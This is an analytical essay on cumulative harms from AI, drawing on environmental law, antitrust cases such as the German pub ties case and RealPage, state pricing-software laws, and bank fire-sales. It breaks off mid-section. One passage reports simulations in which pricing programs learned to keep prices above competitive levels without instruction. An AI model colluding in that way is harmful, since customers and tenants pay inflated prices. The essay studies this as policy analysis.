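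Suppose the trout in a lake start to die out once more than 100 tonnes of phosphate a year reach the water. Farms contribute 40 tonnes, existing factories contribute 30, and housing that the council has already approved will add 15, for a total of 85. A proposed factory would add 10 tonnes, bringing the total to 95, which is still below the limit. However, a dairy in the next county is likely to expand and add another 8 tonnes, which would bring the total to 103. The regulator can refuse the factory, make it discharge less, or find reductions elsewhere. If she had studied only the factory, she would have compared its 10 tonnes with the limit of 100 and approved it.

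The estimates are rarely so exact. If the farms contribute anything from 30 to 50 tonnes, the total is between 93 and 113 tonnes. Nelson suggests presenting such results as scenarios and changing the rules as evidence comes in.

Ordinary impact assessments tend to treat other polluters as part of the background. Nelson (2025) explains in *Law and Cumulative Environmental Problems* that a cumulative assessment identifies them. This gives the regulator more ways to reduce the damage. For example, the farms might be able to cut 3 tonnes more cheaply than the factory.

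Scientists can estimate how much phosphate kills trout, but how many trout the lake should have is a value judgment. In Nelson's example of a desert oasis, how much change people accept might depend on whether they value it as cultural heritage or as the home of an endangered fish. She therefore wants officials to explain openly why they chose a particular matter of concern and limit.

Nelson's book, *Regulating a Thousand Cuts*, argues that law has to perform four functions. Conceptualization defines what the law protects and what condition is acceptable. Information covers the state of what is protected and everything that affects it. Intervention keeps the total harm within the acceptable limit, and coordination gets agencies and contributors to work from the same definitions and data. Nelson doubts that coordination will arise by itself, because the contributors are numerous, have different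 goals and may not know of one another.

### Shifting baselines

Slow damage is hard to notice because younger people never saw the earlier conditions and older people forget them. Researchers call this shifting baseline syndrome. Nelson cites studies that found it among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania, and in people's views of water supplies in Alaska and wildlife in Bolivia.

The same thing could happen with job applications, which had risen from 29 to 63 per job on Freelancer.com by 2024. Suppose a labour ministry began reviewing the number each year and treated an annual rise of up to 5 per cent as harmless. After ten years of 5 per cent rises, each job would attract about 103 applications, but no review would have found a problem. A ministry that compared each year's number with the original 29 would see that it had more than tripled.

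Officials can debate whether 103 applications per job is too many only if somebody recorded the earlier figure of 29. Such records can't be collected after a technology has spread, which is a good reason to start measuring before anyone has proved harm. The earlier figure does not settle what the number should be, however. Nelson points out that ecosystems change constantly and have no natural resting point, and the same is true of labour markets.

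### The American duty to study

Environmental impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a railway, it must study and describe the effects. It may then approve the project however bad those effects are. In 2025 the Supreme Court called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

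For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, federal rules also required agencies to consider cumulative effects. An agency had to add a project's impact to that of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person" carried them out (definition quoted in Paterson, 2026, *After Cumulative Effects*).

The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* weakened this duty in May 2025. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that licenses railways studied the line itself, but did not analyse in detail the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil at its destination. An appeal court rejected the study for that reason, but all eight Supreme Court justices who took part disagreed. According to *The Future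 of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), the majority held that an agency need not study separate projects, particularly those outside its authority, and that judges should defer to its decision about where one project ends and another begins.

The case concerned a railway's knock-on effects, not the combined damage of several projects to the same valley, and the majority did not say it was ending cumulative assessment. But a cumulative assessment by definition considers other projects, so Kranz and Perls doubt that courts will still insist on one where no regulation requires it.

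The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote the regulations, withdrew them in an interim rule in February 2025 and made the change final on 8 January 2026. The council reasons in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that its power to bind other agencies came from a 1977 presidential order, which President Trump had revoked. Each agency now writes its own procedures. In September 2025 the council advised agencies that NEPA does not require them to analyse other projects separate in time or place, according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

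Courts have followed the Supreme Court's lead. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, reviewed the first year of rulings. In one, judges let the federal energy regulator study a pipeline's expansion without including compressor replacements it had already approved. In another, the court let the Forest Service assess a mine without also assessing a housing development.

Paterson uses the Keystone XL oil pipeline to show how much a study could omit under the new rule. The State Department's 2014 study estimated that producing, refining and burning the pipeline's oil would release about 147 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Most of that would come from burning the fuel, which the department does not regulate, so it could have studied only the effects of building the pipeline and pumping the oil. In 2018 a judge also ordered the department to consider Keystone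 together with another pipeline, the Alberta Clipper. Paterson thinks the new rule would have prevented that order because the department regulated only one of the two. But the department had also issued the Alberta Clipper's border permit, which makes this example weaker.

The majority had practical reasons for its rule. Agencies afraid of being sued were writing ever longer studies, and the Keystone document was 3,600 pages long. Agencies may still study more than the minimum. The majority also expected other agencies to review the wells and refineries, although Kranz and Perls note that it offered no evidence for this. Even if those agencies do, they can miss the total effect by reviewing each project separately, as would happen with the sales agents.

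A similar rule for AI would exclude most structural hazards. The developer of a language model is separate in time and place from the employers and job applicants who use it, and a regulator of models has no authority over hiring. The regulator could publish a thorough study of the model without mentioning the labour market.

Most other countries still include cumulative assessment in their laws. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, searched the national laws of 195 countries and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113. They warn that many of these laws will achieve little unless governments implement them better.

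### The Dutch nitrogen case

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 goes further than NEPA. If a project is likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects", the authorities must assess it. They may approve it only once they are certain it will not harm the site's integrity. The main exception is for projects that serve an overriding public interest and have no alternative, in which case the government must compensate for the damage.

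The Netherlands has a dense population, many livestock and more than 100 protected sites that are sensitive to nitrogen. Ammonia from manure and nitrogen oxides from engines settle on heaths and bogs, where they feed grasses that crowd out rarer plants. For each type of habitat, ecologists estimate a critical load, the amount of nitrogen above which the habitat is at risk of damage. They measure it in moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, and one mole weighs 14 grams.

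In July 2015 the Dutch government introduced a national programme, the Integrated Approach to Nitrogen. It forecast how far cleaner barns and other measures would reduce nitrogen, and allowed new projects to add back part of the expected reduction. A project needed a permit if it added more than 1 mole of nitrogen per hectare per year to a site. Between 0.05 and 1 mole, it generally only had to notify the authorities. Below 0.05 moles, or 0.7 grams, it needed neither a permit nor a notification.

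Small deposits matter because they add up. A hypothetical bog has a critical load of 500 moles and already receives 1,500. If 200 farms each add half a mole, each adds only a thousandth of the critical load and none needs a permit, but together they add 100 moles, a fifth of the critical load.

The programme's designers had allowed for the total of these small deposits, but their allowance depended on reductions that had not yet happened. Suppose officials expect new measures to remove 100 moles from a bog that starts with 1,500, and immediately let new projects add 60. If the measures work, the bog ends up with 1,460 moles. If they remove only 30, it ends up with 1,530, more than before the programme began.

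Two environmental groups challenged permits that relied on the programme. In November 2018 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a country could assess many projects together, and could exempt small deposits, if no reasonable scientific doubt remained about the effect on the site. But officials could not count the benefits of future measures that were still uncertain. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, held that the programme failed this test. It added that the government could not justify new projects with measures it already had to take to preserve a site.

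The ruling stopped permits for farms, roads and houses across the country, stalling about 18,000 projects, according to press reports. Thousands of businesses, mostly farms, had notified the authorities as the rules required, but now had no valid permission for their activities. Farms with older permits could carry on, even if they emitted far more. Those left without permission could complain that the limit fell on whoever came last, as could the twenty-sixth firm in the sales-agent model.

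In 2020 the government lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour to make room for housing. In 2021 it exempted nitrogen emissions from construction, arguing that they were temporary and small. The Council of State struck down the exemption in 2022, again because nobody had shown that the protected sites would be safe.

Greenpeace then sued over the condition of the sites themselves. On 22 January 2025 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully by letting them deteriorate. It ordered the government to bring half of the nitrogen-sensitive area below its critical load by the end of 2030, starting with the most vulnerable habitats, or pay a penalty of 10 million euros. The 50 per cent target was already in Dutch law. The government appealed.

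In Nelson's terms, the Dutch were strong on conceptualization and information. They had mapped the sites, set limits and built a computer model, AERIUS, that estimates how much nitrogen a particular barn or road will add to each site. They were weak on intervention. For years the government had allowed deposits well above the limits, and then it approved new projects based on forecasts. By the time the courts enforced the law, any way of complying would cause hardship.

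Critics say that the Dutch also count quantities too small to matter. After the programme collapsed, officials considered additions as small as 0.005 moles per hectare per year. Germany, which applies the same directive, disregarded anything below about 21 moles, more than 4,000 times as much. A Dutch housing project can be blocked over a deposit that no instrument could detect in the field. But Germany's higher threshold could allow hundreds of projects to worsen a site that is already at three times its critical load.

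### Smuha's proposals for AI

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) proposes borrowing from environmental law to deal with AI. Smuha distinguishes harm to an individual, to a group of individuals, and to society. Police who use a biased face-recognition system, for example, may harm the person they wrongly stop and everyone else treated the same way. They also harm society, because all its members, including those the system never scans, have an interest in equal treatment.

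Societal harm in this sense only partly overlaps with structural hazards. A single police force using a biased system can cause societal harm, and could stop it by switching the system off. Smuha also defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, whereas each use that contributes to a structural hazard may be acceptable. Her explanation of why individual lawsuits fail applies to both societal harm and structural hazards.

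She describes three obstacles. People may not know that an AI system has harmed them (the knowledge gap problem). Their own loss may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or they may have agreed to the practice because they benefit from it (the egocentrism problem). An applicant in the invented labour market could face all three, because she cannot tell why she got no interview, each rival's tool reduced her chance of one only very slightly, and she has since bought the tool herself.

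Environmental law gets round these obstacles by letting people act for the public without showing that they have suffered harm. Smuha proposes three such mechanisms for AI:

- Public bodies and companies would have to assess a system's effects on society before using it, publish the assessment and invite comments.
- A public agency would monitor AI's effects over time, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment.
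- Anyone could request information about AI that public authorities use, comment on plans to introduce it, and go to court if an authority ignored the rules. She would consider extending these rights to private systems that shape public life, such as social media.

The Dutch case shows how powerful the right to sue can be. Environmental groups brought the cases that ended the nitrogen programme, without having to own any of the damaged bogs. But they had a clear rule to enforce. A group with the right to sue over AI's effect on hiring would still need a law that set a limit on the harm.

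Smuha criticised the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act for judging each high-risk system in isolation, without considering the possible effects of widespread or long-term use. The draft also gave citizens no right to complain to a regulator. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 lets anyone report a suspected breach to a national authority, and requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. These changes help with her first and third proposals. But a complaint must be about a breach of the Act, and thousands of uses that comply with it can together cause harm.

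She acknowledges that the analogy is limited because an oil spill is easier to monitor than the rule of law, although existing indices break the latter into parts that researchers can score. She also warns against AI-specific remedies for problems that have other causes as well. For example, an agency that monitored only AI might miss that a recession had doubled the number of applicants.

### Cameras and sensors in cities

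Cities are a good place to try cumulative assessment, because public authorities approve many of the digital projects there. Christofi (2023), in *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*, treats residents' rights as what needs protection and each new project as a source of pressure on them.

She imagines a city that installs cameras at busy junctions to improve safety. It then puts sensors in parks to see how people exercise, counts passengers at bus stops, and fits street lights with noise meters that dim the lights when people are loud at night. Each project has a good aim and its own privacy safeguards, so a lawyer could find each one proportionate. Together, the projects might let someone reconstruct a person's day, or make people wary of using public squares. The loss of privacy can then weaken other rights, such as the freedom to join a protest.

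Existing assessments are poorly suited to finding cumulative impacts. EU data protection law requires an assessment for projects that pose a high risk to people's rights, but it doesn't expressly require the assessor to consider other projects. Authorities do not have to publish the results, so the next assessor cannot build on them. Courts are unlikely to make up for these limits, since they prefer to decide on present facts. When campaigners challenged a police trial of face recognition in Britain, the Court of Appeal declined to consider what the police might do with the technology later.

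Christofi cites research that found 321 smart-city initiatives in Amsterdam, with no central strategy. The city has since required anyone who collects data with devices in public spaces to report the devices, and it keeps a register of the sensors. Christofi recommends that cities also publish their impact assessments and carry out a strategic assessment, which examines a whole plan before officials approve the individual projects. For the strategic assessment, a city would ask other agencies for their data, consult residents, and describe the current state of people's rights before predicting how new projects would change it.

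Deciding when there are too many sensors is hard. Surveys could show whether residents feel watched, and visitor counts could show whether people avoid monitored squares. Neither would reveal a point at which privacy collapses, and there may be no such point. A city could still use the results to compare plans, or require stronger reasons for each new project as the pressure on privacy grows.

### A protected site, a critical load and a register for AI

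To apply the Dutch approach to AI, a government would need an equivalent for each part of the approach. The table compares nitrogen with two AI cases.

| | Nitrogen | AI-written job applications | City sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected thing | A bog or other habitat | Newcomers' chance of a first job | Freedom to use public space unobserved |
| Boundary | The mapped edge of the site | An occupation in one region | The city limits |
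| Limit | Critical load | A minimum that legislators choose | No agreed number |
| Register | Permits and notifications | Counts from vendors | Sensors reported to the city |
| Who can refuse a new use | The permit authority | Nobody at present | The city, for its own projects |

The labour market is too broad to be the equivalent of a protected site, because people could disagree about whether it was getting better or worse. Newcomers' chance of a first job is narrower, and a ministry could measure it as the share of jobs that go to people without a work history. Protecting only that would leave out other interests. For example, AI might help newcomers in one occupation while making it harder for people over 50 to find work. Online work also crosses borders, so a national ministry would see only part of the market.

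Ecologists can estimate a critical load for nitrogen by exposing plots of heath to different amounts and watching what grows. Nobody can do the same with whole labour markets, and a market's limit may move as people adapt. Employers on Freelancer.com could turn to reputation scores, for example, whereas a bog has no comparable way to adjust. The closest equivalent to a critical load is a fixed capacity, such as the number of messages that staff can read or requests that a library's web servers can handle. For most other AI harms, the limit would have to be a political choice, such as a minimum share of jobs for newcomers.

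A limit is also of little use without a tool like AERIUS to connect it to individual projects. AERIUS can estimate how much nitrogen one barn will add to one bog, but economists cannot yet say how much 1,000 more subscriptions to a writing tool would reduce newcomers' chances. Until they can, a regulator could tell that a limit had been passed but would struggle to decide which uses to change.

*Information*, a later chapter of the same book (Nelson, 2025), separates the pressures on a matter of concern into lawful regulated activities, unlawful activities, unregulated activities and background causes. In the hiring example, monthly reports from large vendors would cover only the first category. Counting applications when they reach employers would be more complete, because it would include those written with any tool or by hand. It would not, however, show which applicants had used which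 tools.

Volunteers sometimes fill such gaps in environmental records, for example by mapping small dams that nobody regulates. Job seekers could likewise share how many applications they send and how many replies they get, although those who did might not be typical. Companies would also have to count the same things, because their totals could not be added together if one counted every draft and another counted only the letters that applicants sent.

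The largest obstacle to applying cumulative assessment to AI is that most uses of AI need no permission. American agencies study a railway, and a Dutch province assesses a barn, because someone has applied to build it. Someone who buys a writing tool doesn't have to apply to anyone. Requiring a permit for every purchase would be absurd, so cumulative assessment suits decisions that public bodies already make, such as buying a diagnostic model for hospitals or approving sensors in a city. For instance, before buying the model for a fiftieth hospital, a health ministry could take into account the 49 that already depend on it. For private uses, a ministry could assess the whole market every year or two and leave any cap or levy to legislation.

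The Dutch experience suggests that governments should set the limit before it is reached and count reductions only after they happen. A government that allowed faster automation today because a retraining scheme might create jobs later would repeat the nitrogen programme's mistake. Governments should also tell companies from the start that permission may change. Nelson notes that people see it as unfair when officials reopen settled decisions, and the Dutch farmers who had notified the authorities had good reason to feel that way.

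Assessing cumulative economic harm also risks shielding existing businesses from competition. In a South African case, an association of fuel retailers challenged the approval of a new filling station. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2007 that officials should have considered the combined effect of many filling stations on the groundwater and on the filling stations already in business. Protecting groundwater is a familiar aim of environmental law, but protecting existing businesses from another competitor may simply keep prices high. A regulator who assessed AI's cumulative effect on an industry would also be tempted to protect existing businesses, and established companies would be the first to supply her with evidence.

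## Antitrust rules for harm from parallel conduct

Competition law, or antitrust, usually helps newcomers against established businesses. Since 1991, EU competition law has also included a test for harm from many ordinary contracts signed separately. The EU's Court of Justice set out the test in a dispute over a pub tenant's deposit.

### The German pub case

In May 1985 the brewery Henninger let a pub in Frankfurt to Stergios Delimitis. The contract required him to buy at least 132 hectolitres of beer a year and to get his soft drinks from the brewery's subsidiaries. He gave up the pub at the end of 1986, and Henninger kept 6,032 marks of his deposit to cover rent, a penalty for buying too little beer, and other costs. Delimitis sued for the money, arguing that European competition law made the contract void.

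Contracts like his had sensible purposes. The brewery provided premises, equipment or a cheap loan, and in return got a reliable customer. One tied pub hardly affected rival breweries, but breweries had tied about 60 per cent of Germany's outlets, according to a European Commission figure that the Frankfurt appeal court cited. That court asked the Court of Justice whether to judge the contract alone or together with all the others.

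In *Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Bräu AG* (1991), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a judge must start by examining the whole bundle of similar contracts. An individual contract breaks the law only if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is that the market is hard for competitors to enter. The judge defines the market, here beer served in German pubs and restaurants, then considers how many outlets are tied compared with how many are free, how long the ties last and how much beer they cover. A large bundle of contracts isn't enough by itself to meet the condition, because a newcomer might still enter by buying a brewery that already has pubs, opening new pubs or selling through independent wholesalers. The Court of Justice did not decide whether 60 per cent was too much. If newcomers can still enter the market, every contract in the bundle is lawful.

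The second condition is that this brewery's contracts contribute significantly to closing the market. That depends on the brewery's market position, its share of the tied outlets and the length of its contracts. Suppose one brewery ties 10 per cent of all pubs for two years at a time, and another ties 4 per cent for 20 years. In an average year, the first brewery's contracts expire at 5 per cent of all pubs, which rivals can then compete to supply, while the second brewery's expire at only 0.2 per cent. The judges accepted that a small brewery with long contracts can contribute as much to closing the market as a larger one with short contracts.

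A regulator who used this method on the 100 sales agents would not measure each agent's effect against a market with no other agents. The method also avoids the but-for test, which defeats many claims for damages, so a brewery cannot defend its contracts by showing that the market would have stayed closed without them.

### Thresholds for small contributors

The European Commission has since set numerical thresholds for both conditions. Under its 2014 notice on agreements of minor importance, a supplier with no more than 5 per cent of the market generally does not contribute significantly to closing it, and the market is unlikely to be closed if similar agreements cover less than 30 per cent of it. Where there is no such bundle of agreements, the market share limits are higher, at 15 per cent for each company, or 10 per cent in total if the companies compete with each other.

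A general exemption also covers most contracts between suppliers and their customers if neither side has more than 30 per cent of its market. Authorities can withdraw the exemption from a company whose contracts are part of a harmful network. In 1992, for example, the Commission withdrew it from the ice-cream maker Langnese-Iglo, whose exclusive contracts helped keep rivals out of German shops.

The Commission can also suspend the exemption for a whole market if parallel networks of similar restrictions cover more than 50 per cent of it. That threshold appears in the older guidelines reproduced in legalguide.ie's *EU Competition Law* and remains in the regulation in force since 2022. Companies get at least six months' notice of a suspension, and neither measure makes past contracts unlawful. Dutch farmers who had followed the nitrogen rules got no such protection when the courts ended the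 programme.

The 5 per cent threshold could miss serious harm, because twenty suppliers with 5 per cent each could close an entire market without any of them exceeding it. The 100 firms in the sales-agent model have 1 per cent each, so a regulator who applied the threshold to them would clear them all, although together they cause $200 million of harm. It would be better to apply the threshold to the companies that supply the agents. If two companies each supplied 50 of the 100 agents, both would far exceed it.

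Companies can also reorganise to stay outside a rule. In 1989 the British government ordered brewers with more than 2,000 pubs to free half of the pubs above that number from their ties, so a brewer with 5,000 pubs had to free 1,500. The large brewers sold thousands of pubs to companies that the order did not cover because they did not brew. Many of the new owners tied their tenants again.

### The American cinema case

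American law had reached a similar result earlier. Motion Picture Advertising made short advertising films and paid cinemas to show them. Its contracts with about 40 per cent of the cinemas in its area barred them from showing other companies' advertising films for up to five years. Together, it and three other companies had exclusive contracts with about 75 per cent of the American cinemas that showed such films for money.

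The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, ordered the company to limit its exclusive contracts to one year. In *FTC v. Motion Picture Advertising Service Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the order without requiring proof of an agreement among the four companies. The company could still benefit from exclusive contracts, but its rivals could bid for each cinema at least once a year.

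The FTC relied on its founding statute, which gives it the power to stop "unfair methods of competition". Only the FTC can sue under that provision, and courts have limited it. In 1984 a federal appeal court struck down an FTC order against makers of lead additives for petrol, who had separately adopted practices that made it easier to match one another's prices. Because the companies had no agreement, the court required evidence that they had meant to restrict competition or had no legitimate business reason for the practices.

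### High prices without an agreement

Rivals' prices can rise together without any contract between them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, applies only to agreements, and the Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel conduct does not by itself prove one. In 1993 the Court added that tacit collusion, where companies keep prices high by anticipating one another's reactions, is not in itself unlawful. That year, European judges held in a case about wood pulp that parallel prices prove collusion only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

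The rule has a practical basis, since a court can order competitors to stop meeting but can hardly order a shop to ignore a competitor's prices.

Software makes this kind of parallel pricing easier. Suppose two shops each earn $1,000 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns $1,500 a day until the other matches the cut, and then both earn $700. When managers check prices once a week, the first shop can gain up to $3,500 before its rival reacts, so it might think the cut worthwhile. If the rival's program reacts within a minute, the gain is about 35 cents, so neither shop cuts its price and customers keep paying the high one.

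Pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other, and prices settled above that level even though the programs didn't communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market much simpler than a real one. The same thing may have happened at the German petrol stations, where margins rose after all the local competitors had adopted pricing software. If each station chose its software independently, it may not have broken any rule.

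### RealPage

American enforcers have had more success where competitors feed their data into the same program. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software many large landlords use to set rents. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their actual rents, leases and vacancies, which its software pooled and used to recommend a price for each flat. They also alleged that the software included features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and that RealPage had illegally monopolised the market for such programs, with a share of about 80 per cent.

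RealPage denied breaking the law, arguing that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that rents were high because of a housing shortage. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants an average of about $70 a month in buildings that used them. That figure comes from an economic model, since nobody could observe what the same apartments would have cost without the software.

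RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to:

- stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends a rent
- train its models only on private data at least 12 months old
- stop its models from estimating local effects for any area smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices
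- stop surveying landlords for sensitive market information, and stop discussing trends based on private data at meetings about the software
- accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government with its case against landlords

The settlement changes the product for every customer at once, so complying does not put a landlord at a disadvantage to RealPage's other customers. But the landlords may all keep using the same program, and the settlement sets no target for rents. If the program can keep prices high using public listings and old data, tenants may notice little difference.

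Some landlords have settled too. Greystar, the largest American apartment manager, reached an agreement with the Justice Department in August 2025. That October, it and 25 other companies agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million to settle a private class action, including $50 million from Greystar. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department proposed a settlement with another large landlord, and the District of Columbia obtained more settlements in a parallel case. A federal court also allowed state attorneys general from both parties to continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords.

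### Where the courts draw the line

Antitrust liability for using the same pricing software as competitors can depend on whether the software shares their confidential data. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not argue on appeal that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another, and each hotel could ignore the software's advice.

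In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived a similar case against hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster, the plaintiffs alleged three things that together could amount to an agreement: the hotels gave a common platform their current private prices and occupancy figures, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed the platform's recommendations very often. The judges found only that the allegations were enough for the case to proceed, not that the hotels had fixed prices.

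Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, said in September that a criminal case would be much harder for the government because it would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. He advised companies to find out what data goes into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether competitors' private information affects the price.

The same distinction can be applied to landlords in one city.

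| How the landlords set rents | Likely position under US federal law |
|---|---|
| They agree on rents with one another | Illegal |
| They pool private data in one program, know that rivals do the same, and nearly always follow its advice | A claim can proceed, on the Third Circuit's reasoning |
| They use one program that keeps each landlord's data separate | Generally lawful |
| They use different programs that learn to match one another | Generally lawful |

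Tenants might pay the same extra rent in all four cases. The harm is a structural hazard only when the landlords neither agree nor pool their data, and federal antitrust law can do little about it in that case.

European law might go a little further. In 2016 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had sent travel agencies a message about a 3 per cent cap on online discounts. It held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message and did not object had taken part in the scheme. An authority could also try to examine the combined effect of all the software licences, as European courts have done with breweries' contracts with pubs. That argument is largely untested, and it would not work against companies that write their own programs.

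### State laws on pricing algorithms

California has tried to make such cases easier to bring. Its AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, whether public or private. The law bans using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was mostly illegal already. It also bans coercing another business into adopting the price the method recommends.

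AB 325 may make more difference by changing procedure. People who sue under California's main antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. More cases should therefore reach the stage where companies must hand over documents, which are often the only way to find out how a pricing program works. A business can still legally follow a shared program's advice if it does so voluntarily and without any agreement.

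New York went further for housing. Since December 2025, it has prohibited landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses rental data from two or more landlords. The state does not have to show that the landlords communicated with each other. Like California, New York made no exception for public data.

RealPage challenged the New York law as a restriction on free speech, and in autumn 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked enforcement of part of it (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). According to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, the judge found the company "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment. New York's attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposes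 the request.

"Marginally" is weak support, and the ruling is not a final judgment, but legislators still have reason to heed it. If a program's recommendation counts as protected speech, a state may find it easier to prohibit competitors from exchanging private data than to prohibit advice based on that data. A ban on exchanging data would not reach separate programs that learn to match one another.

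### Agreements to slow down

The ban on agreements can also hinder a remedy. The firms in the sales-agent model could avoid their losses with a binding agreement to deploy fewer agents, but antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less.

AI developers faced this difficulty in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development and work more on safety. He wanted the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption. OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind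 on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim 2026).

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking triple damages and an injunction. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. Their complaint contains no leaked emails or minutes. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and treat Amodei's essay as an offer that his rivals accepted. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. A court may find that publicly supporting a slowdown is different from committing to one.

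The subscribers do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are false. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August, and that all of them may ask Congress for rules. They cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several AI companies as an early sign of coordination. But the statement's description of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development also fits a structural hazard.

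American courts have been unwilling to accept that argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to careless work and endangered the public. The Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who say that a race makes them compromise on safety would be making much the same argument. They would face less legal risk if they shared information about a security flaw or designed a common test, since neither requires anyone to delay a product.

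Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, responded to the idea of an exemption within days. On 15 September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulation at the same time. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out, while the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

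Two days later, the EU's competition chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A top American official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed safety work before deciding whether it was a problem. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

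The companies continued to ask for antitrust relief, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, much more than the narrow waiver Amodei had proposed. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

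The antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly reject a formal antitrust exemption, and several want official guidance instead. One points out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. A favourite proposal is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. One respondent would rather have the government regulate AI directly. Companies that slowed down because a law required it would not need an exemption.

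Even with a business review letter, subscribers could still sue the companies for triple damages, because the letter states only the Justice Department's own intentions. Congress has reduced that risk for joint research ventures that notify the government by making their members liable only for actual damages. But Congress wrote that law for companies that want to do research together, and it would be hard to apply to companies that have agreed to do less.

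## Financial regulation of risk to the whole system

Antitrust cases usually depend on an agreement or a contract. Banks can cause one another to fail without either, by selling the same assets when prices fall. Since the 2008 financial crisis, financial regulators have built several tools to reduce this danger, and officials in other fields might be able to use some of them on AI.

### How sound banks fail together

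Suppose ten banks each own $100 billion of the same bonds. Each has borrowed $95 billion to buy them. The other $5 billion is its capital, money from its owners, who bear losses before its lenders do. The law requires each bank to have capital worth at least 5 per cent of its assets.

The bonds then lose 1 per cent of their value. Each bank now has $4 billion of capital and $99 billion of bonds, a ratio of 4 per cent. To get back to 5 per cent, it must sell $19 billion of bonds and repay some of its debt. If every $100 billion of sales lowers the price by another 1 per cent, one bank can sell alone with little damage. But if all ten sell, the price drops by another 1.9 per cent, and each bank finishes with a ratio of 2.9 per cent, lower than if nobody had sold.

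| This bank's capital ratio afterwards | The other nine keep their bonds | The other nine sell |
|---|---|---|
| This bank keeps its bonds | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| This bank sells | 4.8% | 2.9% |

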